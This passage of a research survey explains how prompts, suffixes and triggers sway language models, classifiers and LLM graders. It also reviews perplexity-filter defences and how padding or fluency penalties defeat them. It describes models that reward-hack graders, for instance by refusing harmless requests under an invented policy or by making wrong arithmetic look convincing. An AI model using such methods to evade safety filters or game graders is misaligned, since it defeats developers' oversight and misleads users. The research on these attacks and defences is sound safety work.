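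Batorski and colleagues provide better evidence on newer models, because they deliberately searched for off-topic prompts and tested the best ones on separate questions. A language model wrote system prompts built around a persona, ritual or style, and a filter rejected any that contained words from a list of task-related terms. For mathematics, the banned words included "number" and "calculate". The search kept the five best of 24 candidates, had the same model write variations of them, and repeated this three times. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks. PromptWizard is an optimizer whose prompts do discuss the task.

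| Target model | Best general-purpose prompt (%) | PromptWizard (%) | Searched off-topic prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

A reader of the winning prompts could hardly have predicted these scores, and the clearest gain was in the largest model. The prompts were still partly related to the task, because they also required the model to answer the user's question directly, and that instruction may have worked through its ordinary meaning. Answer format probably matters too. A prompt found on medical multiple-choice questions scored 14% on grade-school arithmetic with OLMo, and about 2% or less with the two smallest models. Scores that low seem more likely to come from answers in the wrong form than from bad arithmetic.

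The same search could also steer models towards particular outputs, and meaning seems to have mattered more for this task. To make models always choose option A, Batorski and colleagues had the writer use themes of being first. On a set of hard science questions, the resulting prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a direct command. Gibberish prompts reached only 56.7%, although they had matched the fluent ones for accuracy. When the desired output had no such theme, plain instructions worked far better with this model. It answered arithmetic problems with a prime number 66% of the time when told to, but only 15% of the time with the best off-topic prompts.

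Irrelevant text can also sharply lower a model's score. Agrawal and colleagues ran their optimizer GEPA in reverse to find additions that lowered the score without contradicting the task or removing any information the model needed. The resulting additions were scattered trivia about things like honey and the Nile. With the trivia in its instructions, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 76% to 10%. People reading the trivia might expect it to be only a mild distraction.

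### Instructions written by a language model

Most prompt optimizers now use a language model to write candidate prompts based on earlier results. An early example is OPRO, from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023). OPRO gives the model a task description, a few examples, and earlier prompts with their scores, then asks it for a better prompt. GEPA also shows it the target model's mistakes, so it can give a reason for each edit. GEPA keeps an edit if it raises the score, but a higher score doesn't show that the reason was right.

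There is good evidence that many of these prompts work through their content. Agrawal and colleagues evolved prompts on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini. Its average score on six tasks rose from 53.0% to 62.0%, most of the way to the 65.2% it reached with prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. As with the evil twins, a quirk of one model can't easily explain this transfer. But the score rose 27.7 points on questions that require several searches and only about 1 point on one of the mathematics sets.

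In an even clearer case, from *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026), the target model had to sort bank customers' queries into 12 categories that the starting prompt didn't name. The exact names appeared only in the feedback on wrong answers. An optimizer that repeatedly revised its best prompt reached 37.2% accuracy. When Yang and Shi added one sentence telling the prompt writer to copy such facts into the prompt, accuracy rose to 85.6%. When every revision started from the original prompt instead, accuracy with the same sentence was only 31.7%, because the writer kept just the four category names it had seen in the first round. On a task where the starting prompt already listed the possible answers, the added sentence lowered accuracy by 6.1 points.

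When the target model already has such facts, it is harder to tell whether the writer's diagnosis matters. Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, report that their optimizer's edits match the failures it diagnosed. With GPT-5 as the writer, GPT-4.1's accuracy on multi-step questions rose from 55.5% to 68.4%. But the match shows only that the writer acted on its diagnosis. The edits could have helped for another reason, such as making answers easier to score.

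One check is to hide the failures from the writer. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared nine ways of choosing what the writer sees, with Qwen3.5-9B as both writer and target. In one, the blind method, the writer saw only the current prompt and a task description, and the optimizer then tested the writer's suggestions on real questions. This method tied for the best average rank over five datasets. Showing the writer only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points against 4.5 for the blind method, but most of that gain came from one mathematics dataset. Without that dataset, the average gains are 1.5 points for failures and 2.5 for the blind method. Differences of about a point are within the noise, since the scores of unchanged prompts moved by that much when retested.

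On the mathematics set, seeing failures raised accuracy from 34.0% to 67.7%, while the blind method reached 46.3%. Some of that gain could have come from advice to be brief rather than advice about mathematics, because answers that ran over a length limit counted as failures.

A harsher check is to give the writer false feedback. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and puzzles about who is lying. If the writer learned from the particular mistakes it saw, the resulting prompts should have been worse, but accuracy did not drop significantly on any of the three tasks. Even prompts trained for 100 rounds on the same wrong answers did not make the model give those answers.

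Melcer and colleagues think that the writer mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step, which doesn't depend on the correct answers. Consistent with this, asking for a better prompt without providing any data improved results on the science and arithmetic tasks. Their experiments could reliably detect only large effects, so wrong answers may still do some undetected harm. Removing the answers from the feedback worsened results on the liar puzzles in some configurations. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) also found that richer, more structured feedback improved prompts more than generic rewriting did. The writer may have more to learn from feedback on planning over many turns than from feedback on single questions.

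Melcer and colleagues then tested the eight sections of one very successful prompt for the liar puzzles separately. They traced the gain to a section that said the puzzles always have definite answers and told the model never to settle for "unknown" too early. That claim is false, because "unknown" is sometimes correct. It entered the prompt after a second model, acting as critic, wrongly marked an "unknown" as a mistake, and the writer turned the criticism into a general rule. The rule raised the score because the target model answered "unknown" too often and was usually wrong when it did.

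The instruction is legible, since anyone who reads it can predict that the model will answer "unknown" less often. The model acts on what the instruction means, but the reason given in it is false. When the feedback included the real answers, the writer usually gave more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". The target model often followed that advice only in part, gave up early, and scored lower.

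## Attack text held to low perplexity

Most of the optimizers described so far were meant to improve the target model's performance, but attackers use similar searches to get a model to do things its developers trained it to refuse. An adversarial suffix is text that an attacker appends to a request and optimizes until the model complies. Zou and colleagues made the technique widely known in 2023 with GCG, the token-swapping search that Melamed and colleagues later used to find evil twins. GCG usually keeps the request fixed and searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

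That score includes no reward for English, so the early suffixes were gibberish and easy to catch. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite a 2023 measurement by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG's strings had a perplexity above 1,000. A perplexity filter catches such strings by scoring each incoming prompt with a language model and rejecting any above a threshold. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes one version that scores the whole prompt and another that scores it in chunks, so that ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower the average and hide a short burst of gibberish.

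### When fluency enters the score

An attacker who expects a filter can have the search optimize for low perplexity too. Thompson and Sklar (2024) did this in *FLRT* with a fluency penalty based on the target model's own probabilities. Perplexity fell as intended, but the prompts didn't become readable. One had a perplexity of only 17.6 under Llama-2-7B but was nonsense to a human reader. Others repeated the same token dozens of times.

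The search used Llama-2-7B's probabilities as a proxy for how natural text sounds. The model learned them from text that people wrote, and they are a fair guide for text of that kind. It gives nearly all other strings a low probability, but gives a few a high one by mistake. Random typing would almost never produce one of these. A search that tries many candidates and keeps the best is much more likely to find one, because it selects for high scores whether or not they are correct. Nonsense also leaves the search freer than English does to choose tokens that help the attack.

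Asking people or another language model to judge fluency would have cost too much, so Thompson and Sklar made perplexity a more reliable proxy for it. First, they averaged the perplexity penalty over several models. If one model gives a nonsense string a perplexity of 17.6 and two others give it 300 (the 300s are invented), averaging the logarithms gives a combined perplexity of about 117, so the string no longer looks fluent. A nonsense string keeps a low score only if all the models give it a low perplexity, which is much rarer.

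Averaging can't correct a mistake that the models share, and repetition is probably one. After a token has appeared several times, language models tend to expect it again. The second change was therefore a separate charge for repetition:

repetition penalty = (C / M) × Σ (occurrences of a token − 1)^1.5

The sum runs over the different tokens in the prompt, M is the prompt's length, and C sets the strength. A token that appears once adds nothing to the sum, one that appears twice adds 1, and one that appears ten times adds 27. Thompson and Sklar usually set C so that a first repeat is worthwhile only if it makes the prompt more than about six times as probable. The formula is crude because it also penalizes repeats of words like "the", which are normal in good English.

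With both changes and a more flexible search, the attacks succeeded on more than 93% of a standard set of harmful requests for three models, with perplexity below 33. A single prompt that had to work for many requests was less fluent, with an average perplexity of 118. Thompson and Sklar describe the results as similar to human writing. Their examples partly support this, since they consist mostly of real words in grammatical phrases, but they shift between topics like a careless forum post. A reader would probably not call them gibberish but would struggle to explain why they work.

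The other part of the usual score, the agreeable opening, is also a proxy, in this case for compliance. Prompts found by searching for a particular opening often contained part of it, which made the model more likely to repeat it. Llama-2 in particular would then produce the opening but go on to refuse.

### The purple problem

Filters are hard to judge when people disagree about what counts as harmful. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, avoided this difficulty by using the harmless rule that a model must never output the word "purple". They trained three chat models on questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make. After training, all three avoided it on every test question, but at most 3.5% of the time with GCG suffixes attached.

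A perplexity filter then separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, which brought the defence back to 100%. Kim and colleagues got past the filter by leaving the gibberish suffix as it was and adding a bland passage about a man buying groceries, repeated five times, to bring down the average. In an invented example, a 100-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000 and 300 tokens of predictable story with a perplexity of 3 have a combined perplexity of about 19. Against the padded prompts, the defence worked on 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of questions, depending on the model. Almost all the padded prompts had lower perplexity than any of the genuine questions, so no upper limit on perplexity could have separated them.

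The story's meaning doesn't matter here, and any predictable text would presumably work. The experiment is strong evidence against scoring the prompt as a whole, but weaker evidence against filters that score it in chunks. A chunk containing only the suffix would still have scored high, so an attacker would have to change the suffix itself to get past that kind of filter.

### Counting pairs of tokens

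Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, ran this harder test, with a measure of fluency that doesn't use a neural network. An n-gram model estimates probabilities by counting short sequences in a body of text. Theirs counts pairs:

P(next token | previous token) = count(previous, next) / count(previous)

They took the counts from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, and added one to each count so that an unseen pair wouldn't have a probability of zero. The filter computes perplexity over a moving window of eight tokens. Its threshold, 38,276, lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. The threshold is this high partly because a model that predicts each token from only the one before it often gives the actual token a low probability.

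When a score comes from counting pairs of adjacent words, anyone can look up which pair raised it and what sort of text that pair usually comes from. A neural network's score can't be traced this way, and a search can find text that the network scores wrongly, such as the string with perplexity 17.6. But counting pairs also misses a great deal. Every pair of adjacent words in "one of the first time to be a lot of the same way" is common, even though the phrase as a whole is meaningless.

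The filter stopped nearly all unadapted suffixes from GCG and from a random search called PRS. Boreiko and colleagues then restricted both searches to text that would pass the filter. Average success across ten models fell only from 89% to 82% for PRS and from 28% to 24% for GCG. PRS places the request inside a fixed, handwritten template, so part of its higher success may come from the template's meaning. On Llama-2-7B, the adapted PRS suffixes used mostly common pairs and hardly any that were missing from the counted text. The adapted GCG suffixes used pairs typical of Reddit unusually often.

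They also compared their filter with one based on Llama-2-7B's own perplexity, using PRS on 50 requests.

| Filter | Attack success | Median computation per attack (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10^16 |
| Token pairs, in windows | 62% | 5.2 × 10^16 |
| Llama-2-7B's perplexity, in windows | 62% | 23.4 × 10^16 |

The attacks adapted to the windowed neural filter also passed a filter that scored the whole prompt. With only 50 requests, a result of 62% is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so the two filters may not be equally strong, but there is no sign that the neural filter blocked more. It made each attack take about four and a half times as much compute, and Boreiko and colleagues warn that this can make a model look safer than it is in tests with a fixed compute budget.

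Stricter thresholds help, but they also reject more ordinary text. When the filter let only 95% of ordinary text through, PRS struggled to exceed 25% success on Llama-2-7B. Even the lenient threshold rejected many readable requests in some other languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated their plainly worded test requests and found that the filter rejected 0.3% in English, 29.0% in German and 68.7% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean.

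### What suffixes change inside a model

Gibberish suffixes often work on requests that weren't used in the search, so they must do something fairly general. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced how a suffix's influence travels through Gemma-2-2B. A chat model's input ends with a few fixed marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. Attention carries information from one token to later ones. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to those markers, nearly all of 1,000 successful attacks failed. Blocking other routes had this effect only occasionally. They also took failed attacks and copied in what attention had delivered to the markers in successful attacks with the same requests, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

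Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix and the request each contributed at the last marker. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other added text, including handwritten instructions to comply, while the request's share nearly vanished in the upper layers. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate more, with a correlation of 0.55 at one layer. Based on this pattern, they tested a defence that cut the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the markers to a tenth of their size. Attack success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, and scores on two general benchmarks dropped by at most 2.2 points.

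Attention to the optimized text varies with its position. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) placed the optimized tokens before the request on a Llama model and found more attention to them in the early layers and less in the later ones. Strong attention in the later layers may therefore be typical of suffixes rather than necessary for this kind of attack.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied how adversarial suffixes affect a model's activations. They calculated a "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes it less likely to refuse harmful ones. The researchers generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and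 tried each suffix on requests it wasn't made for. The further a suffix pushed the activations away from refusal, the more likely it was to succeed.

Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. A suffix found for one topic can therefore work on a very different one, so it probably doesn't carry a hidden argument about the topic. The measured activations together explained 69% of the variation in a Qwen model but only 19% in Llama 3.2.

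Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, tried to identify the concepts that attack suffixes change in a model's internal state. For each of 1,036 concepts, they had language models write matching pairs of stories, one showing the concept and one its opposite, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. They then compared a model's state with and without a suffix, just before it replied. In three models, suffixes moved the state towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request written in cipher.

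The dictionary's labels are weak evidence that Qwen3-8B takes the gibberish for a coded request, because the dictionary was built around safety and any large shift was likely to get a safety-related name. Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that a neighbouring concept can produce the same reading. Their intervention is more persuasive. Pushing Qwen3-8B's activations back against the shifted directions lowered the average harmfulness score of its replies from 0.527 to 0.079, while random pushes of the same size lowered it only to 0.377. On Llama-3.1-8B, the targeted push lowered the score from 0.340 to 0.201, and random ones had almost no effect.

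The suffixes in these experiments seem to differ from the garbled passages that Duan and colleagues studied. Those passages supplied facts that a model could recover, whereas a suffix mainly changes how the model treats a request already stated in plain words. A researcher with access to the activations can partly explain this effect, but someone who sees only the text still can't predict it. The experiments used GCG-style gibberish, so they don't directly show how fluent attack text works.

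### Persuasion and exact tokens

Some fluent attacks do not come from a token search. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 such attacks from more than 40 public sources, including role-play, invented characters with special permissions, and hypothetical scenarios. The persuasion is spread across the whole text, so removing a short string would not stop the attack from working. They tested the attacks on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Four models refused every attack, and nearly all the successes came from the other two.

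| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Random changes to 10% of characters | 15.2% |
| Deleting text from the end | 13.2% |
| Seven rewrites that keep the meaning, with a vote | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% |

The perplexity filter flagged no prompts in 3,000 checks, at any of five thresholds, so it can't have caused the small improvement in the last row. That improvement roughly indicates how much results vary between runs. On one model, the apparent change was 13 points. Given this variation, the table doesn't show that rewriting made the models less safe, but it also gives no sign that rewriting protected them.

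Gibberish suffixes are far more fragile than role-play prompts. Pratap and colleagues cite published figures showing that changing 10% of the characters cut GCG's success rate to below 1%. In the purple experiments, having ChatGPT paraphrase the prompt before the target model saw it stopped essentially every plain suffix. These suffixes depend on their exact tokens, which paraphrasing replaces. A role-play survives because the paraphrase keeps its scenario.

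Kim and colleagues also combined a gibberish suffix with a plain instruction telling the paraphraser to copy the suffix exactly, and the defence's effectiveness fell from nearly 100% to between 10% and 38%. The same prompt therefore worked in two ways, on the paraphraser through the instruction's meaning and on the target model through the exact tokens of the preserved suffix.

An attack that works through meaning may not look suspicious. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read for the user, such as an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that even a perfectly safe model could follow such an instruction, because it looks legitimate to the model. "Forward this message to the following address" is fluent and clear. It becomes an attack because of who wrote it and where it appears,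 which perplexity doesn't measure.

A fluent prompt found by token search may contain a persuasive appeal, a few tokens that happen to work, or both. If a faithful paraphrase loses the effect, the effect probably depended on the exact wording.

### Perplexity filters in use

Perplexity filters are still useful as a first check that takes little compute. *Jailbreak Protection*, NVIDIA's guide to its NeMo Guardrails software, describes one that scores the beginning and end of a prompt separately, so padding at the front should do less to hide a suffix. It caught 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and wrongly flagged 0.04% of other prompts. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, which guaranteed that the filter would catch 49. That detection rate doesn't show how well the filter would work on new suffixes, especially ones optimized to pass it.

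The other filter divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, which come from long, fluent text. This is a reasonable way to look for elaborate role-plays, and it might catch the repeated grocery story too, but many legitimate prompts are also long and fluent. At the default setting, the filter caught 31% of a mixed set of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the other prompts. Both filters compute perplexity with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. NVIDIA intends them only for English because they raise many more false alarms on other languages and on code.

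## Ordinary phrases that mislead classifiers and automatic graders

A chat model writes a whole reply, but a classifier only picks one of a few labels, and a single common word can change its pick. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for strings that push a classifier towards a chosen wrong label when placed in front of any input. They called these strings universal adversarial triggers. The search looks for the trigger t that minimizes

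average over inputs x of loss(wrong label, model(t + x))

The search starts with a filler such as "the the the" and uses gradients to choose replacement words, much as AutoPrompt did a year later. Because it optimizes an average over many inputs, the trigger can't depend on the content of any one input and has to exploit something the model does in general.

Wallace and colleagues searched for phrases that would make a model mislabel positive film reviews. They banned words that express sentiment, to rule out obvious answers such as "awful". The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

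One everyday word was enough to mislead classifiers on SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. Each SNLI example pairs a photo caption with a second sentence, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the caption, contradiction if the caption rules it out, and neutral otherwise. The table gives three classifiers' accuracy on entailment pairs. The search for such words used only ESIM and DA.

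| Word placed before the hypothesis | ESIM (%) | DA (%) | DA-ELMo (%) | DA's usual new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 | |
| nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 | contradiction |
| never | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.15 | contradiction |
| sad | 1.51 | 0.50 | 0.71 | neutral |
| championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 | neutral |

When "nobody" was added to the front, DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. Some of the new labels are defensible, since a person might read "nobody" as a clumsy negation, or "sad" as a detail that the caption doesn't support. But a person would hesitate over many of these broken sentences, while DA's labels were almost uniform.

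Contradiction pairs were much harder to flip, and accuracy on them stayed between about 61% and 80%. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't add words that match every caption.

### Triggers that read as phrases

Strings like "zoning tapping fiennes" are easy to spot. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, replaced the word-by-word search with a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. They used the classifier's gradient to adjust the numbers, which changes the whole phrase, and kept them close to their starting values because distant values produce bad text. After 256 such searches, they chose the phrase with the best combination of low classifier accuracy and low GPT-2 loss (the logarithm of perplexity).

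One new trigger, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", lowered a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%. Another, "combined energy efficiency", lowered its accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 20.0%. Triggers from the older search were somewhat more damaging, but in side-by-side comparisons, people judged the new ones more natural 78% of the time. When raters saw one text at a time, they called 44% of the new attack texts natural, compared with 23% of the older ones and 83% of genuine text. On SNLI, the new triggers had a lower GPT-2 loss than the dataset's own sentences, so a perplexity filter would have been unlikely to reject them.

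The film reviews are better evidence than SNLI that these phrases mislead classifiers for reasons unrelated to their meaning. One SNLI trigger was "the man drowned in hospital and died in". Adding it to a hypothesis changes the claim, so the original label may no longer be correct. "Combined energy efficiency" makes no claim about a film, so adding it should not make a hostile review favourable.

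### Words that go with a label

The leading explanation for SNLI is that the classifiers learned which words tend to accompany each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced these patterns to the way people wrote the dataset. Paid workers saw a caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and many took shortcuts. Negation is a quick way to contradict a caption, and "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity. Cats turn up in contradictions, probably because many of the photos show dogs. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and so couldn't judge whether it followed from the caption, got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

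Patterns like these are known as dataset artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90% of those containing "sleeping" are, the ratio of the two rates is 2.7 and the PMI, using natural logarithms, is about 0.99. A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of zero.

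"Nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI, and most of the other triggers also rank near the top for their labels. Wallace and colleagues then tried high-ranking words directly, without running the search. "No" cut DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.3%, and "tv" cut it to 1.5%. Unlike "no", "tv" doesn't suggest a denial. It presumably became associated with contradiction because workers contradicted outdoor scenes by writing that the people were watching television.

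Artefacts don't account for every trigger. "Conspicuous" and "adoptive" worked as triggers although their PMI with the target label was unremarkable. Word associations also explain little in reading comprehension, where a model picks the answer to a question from a paragraph. A trigger found by search, which contained "new york", made one model answer "new york" to 47% of "where" questions. Inserting the name alone worked on 17%, and surrounding it with words that often appear near such answers worked on 20%.

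An artefact may be far too weak for anyone to notice. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test that takes account of how often a word occurs:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the share of the word's n occurrences that carry a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is one third in SNLI. If 40% of a word's occurrences carry one label, z is about 0.8 for a word seen 30 times but about 24 for a word seen 30,000 times. In SNLI, the words most strongly tied to "neutral" by this test are "for" and "to". Gardner and colleagues gave a trained classifier single words as the entire input. Words with high z raised its probability for the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with low z did.

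Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the correlation between a word and a label. In a two-label version of the problem, suppose the people building a dataset throw out a fraction r of the examples in which a word appears with the "wrong" label. In the remaining examples, the word appears with the other label with probability 1/(2 − r), or two thirds if r is one half, however large the dataset grows.

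Gardner and colleagues argue that in a real test of language understanding, no single word should predict the label. That is a strict standard, because "amazing" is associated with praise partly because of its meaning. But they point out that its meaning in a particular sentence depends on the other words. In "The trailer was amazing and the film was not", a reader uses the whole sentence, while a classifier that relies on the association counts "amazing" in the film's favour. The classifier learned the association from genuine reviews, and it holds on average, but it can be wrong for a particular sentence.

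### Empty answers that earn full marks

Automatic graders are language models that mark other models' answers, often to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a flaw in them when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no. Partway through training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the finished model's responses contained only the words "Thought Process:". Another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The grader marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct. The run included a small KL penalty, but the model still moved far from its starting point.

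Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of graders ten responses to questions from five datasets. The responses had no content, so a correct grader would reject them all. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openings such as "Solution", some in other languages.

| Grader | Empty responses accepted, average (%) | Worst combination of response and dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
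| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Ordinary accuracy tests did little to reveal this weakness. On real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human markers almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 versus 0.90 on a scale that corrects for chance). Claude 4 Sonnet did worst on a single blank space, which it accepted on 57.7% of one set of mathematics problems.

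Word associations may explain some of this, since "Solution" often comes before a correct solution, but they don't obviously explain why a blank space also misleads graders. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large graders solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own result, neglecting the response. When they removed the question from the grader's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average error fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, so their suggestion can't be the whole explanation. Having the grader reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average error to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, so it wasn't a reliable fix.

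To repair the flaw, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write worked answers to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture to produce Master-RM-7B. None of the ten test responses appeared in the fragments, and the new grader was about as accurate as before on real answers. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same model on only those examples, already had an average error of 1.1%, so the fragments mainly removed the remaining weak spots. The tests used a fixed list of responses, but a model in training can produce others that fool the grader.

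### Why training finds ordinary phrases

The gibberish suffixes in the previous section came from searches over the whole vocabulary. A model in training generates only text it is already fairly likely to write, so the tricks it finds tend to be readable even if nobody asks for fluency. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, describes experiments in which Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly rewarded one chosen word. Final accuracy was 0.6% when the word was "python" and levelled off at 64.3% when it was the opening "Certainly", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. The damage depended on how much more reward answers with the word received than other answers, multiplied by how often the model wrote the word at the start. A false reward that came only half the time did no such harm, because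 the model never learned to pursue it.

Gibberish suffixes also depend on their exact tokens, whereas many variations of an empty opening work. Zhao and colleagues looked for sentences similar to their original openings and found that "Let's do this step by step." fooled GPT-4o on 50% of the arithmetic questions. Small changes in wording still mattered, however. "Solution" succeeded on 40.1% of the same questions and "The solution" on only 7.6%. Readers can see that neither is an answer, but they couldn't predict or explain from the wording why a grader would accept one far more often than the other.

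The style a grader rewards usually comes mixed with real content. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined models trained against a process reward model, a grader that scores the steps of a solution. Training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing the trained answers while keeping their mathematics lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain seems to have come from wording. The rest of the gain may not reflect sound mathematics either, because in one run the score rose above 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero.

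### Newer graders

Graders that reason at length before giving a score are harder to fool with a stock phrase, but training can find longer texts that fool them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B against a small reasoning grader. After about 1,000 steps, the Llama model had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented policy that banned them, and add a note praising its own refusal. Asked for an essay on good habits, it replied that platform policy forbade writing text. A much larger grader, gpt-oss-120b, gave these responses high scores, even after Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at the trick. On a public creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

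Unlike "Thought process:", these responses work at least partly through their meaning. A person who knows that a grader will read the text can see why the policy was invented. In a related experiment, GPT-4.1 treated made-up requirements in a response as if the user had set them. The trick is therefore closer to the prompt injections in the previous section than to a trigger word.

Wrong answers can also pass a grader by looking right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model trained on arithmetic against a grader that had no reference answers. The share of answers the grader passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict vote among three graders from different model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, so a quirk of one grader can't explain the result. A hurried person might accept some of those answers too.

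Even a grader that applies its instructions correctly can reward worse text. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model's answers to medical questions before and after training, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as graders. The graders preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when given the list of criteria used in training, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when not given the list. The training had produced answers that met the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the list left out.

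## Agents trained to talk to each other in English words

The graders in the previous section were frozen, but a reader trained alongside the writer can learn a private code with it. Researchers first studied this under controlled conditions between 2017 and 2020, in work called emergent communication, using networks far smaller than today's language models. In the usual setup, one network sends a message, another acts on it, and both get a reward if the task succeeds.

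The reward depends only on the outcome. Suppose a message has to pick out one of 12 objects, and the two networks share a vocabulary of 12 words. There are 12!, or about 479 million, ways to pair the words with the objects, and any of them earns the full reward if both networks use it. Training the networks on English first makes them start with the English pairing, but nothing in the reward keeps them there.

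### Codes that start from nothing

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) built a game for two networks that had no language. One network saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, which makes 64 objects. The other had to report two of those properties and could ask two questions. Each question and each answer was a single symbol. The networks trained on 80% of the objects and learned to get all of those right in every version of the game. The last column gives their accuracy on the remaining objects, which combined familiar properties in new ways.

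| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answering network remembers earlier rounds | Accuracy on new objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6 |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5 |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4 |

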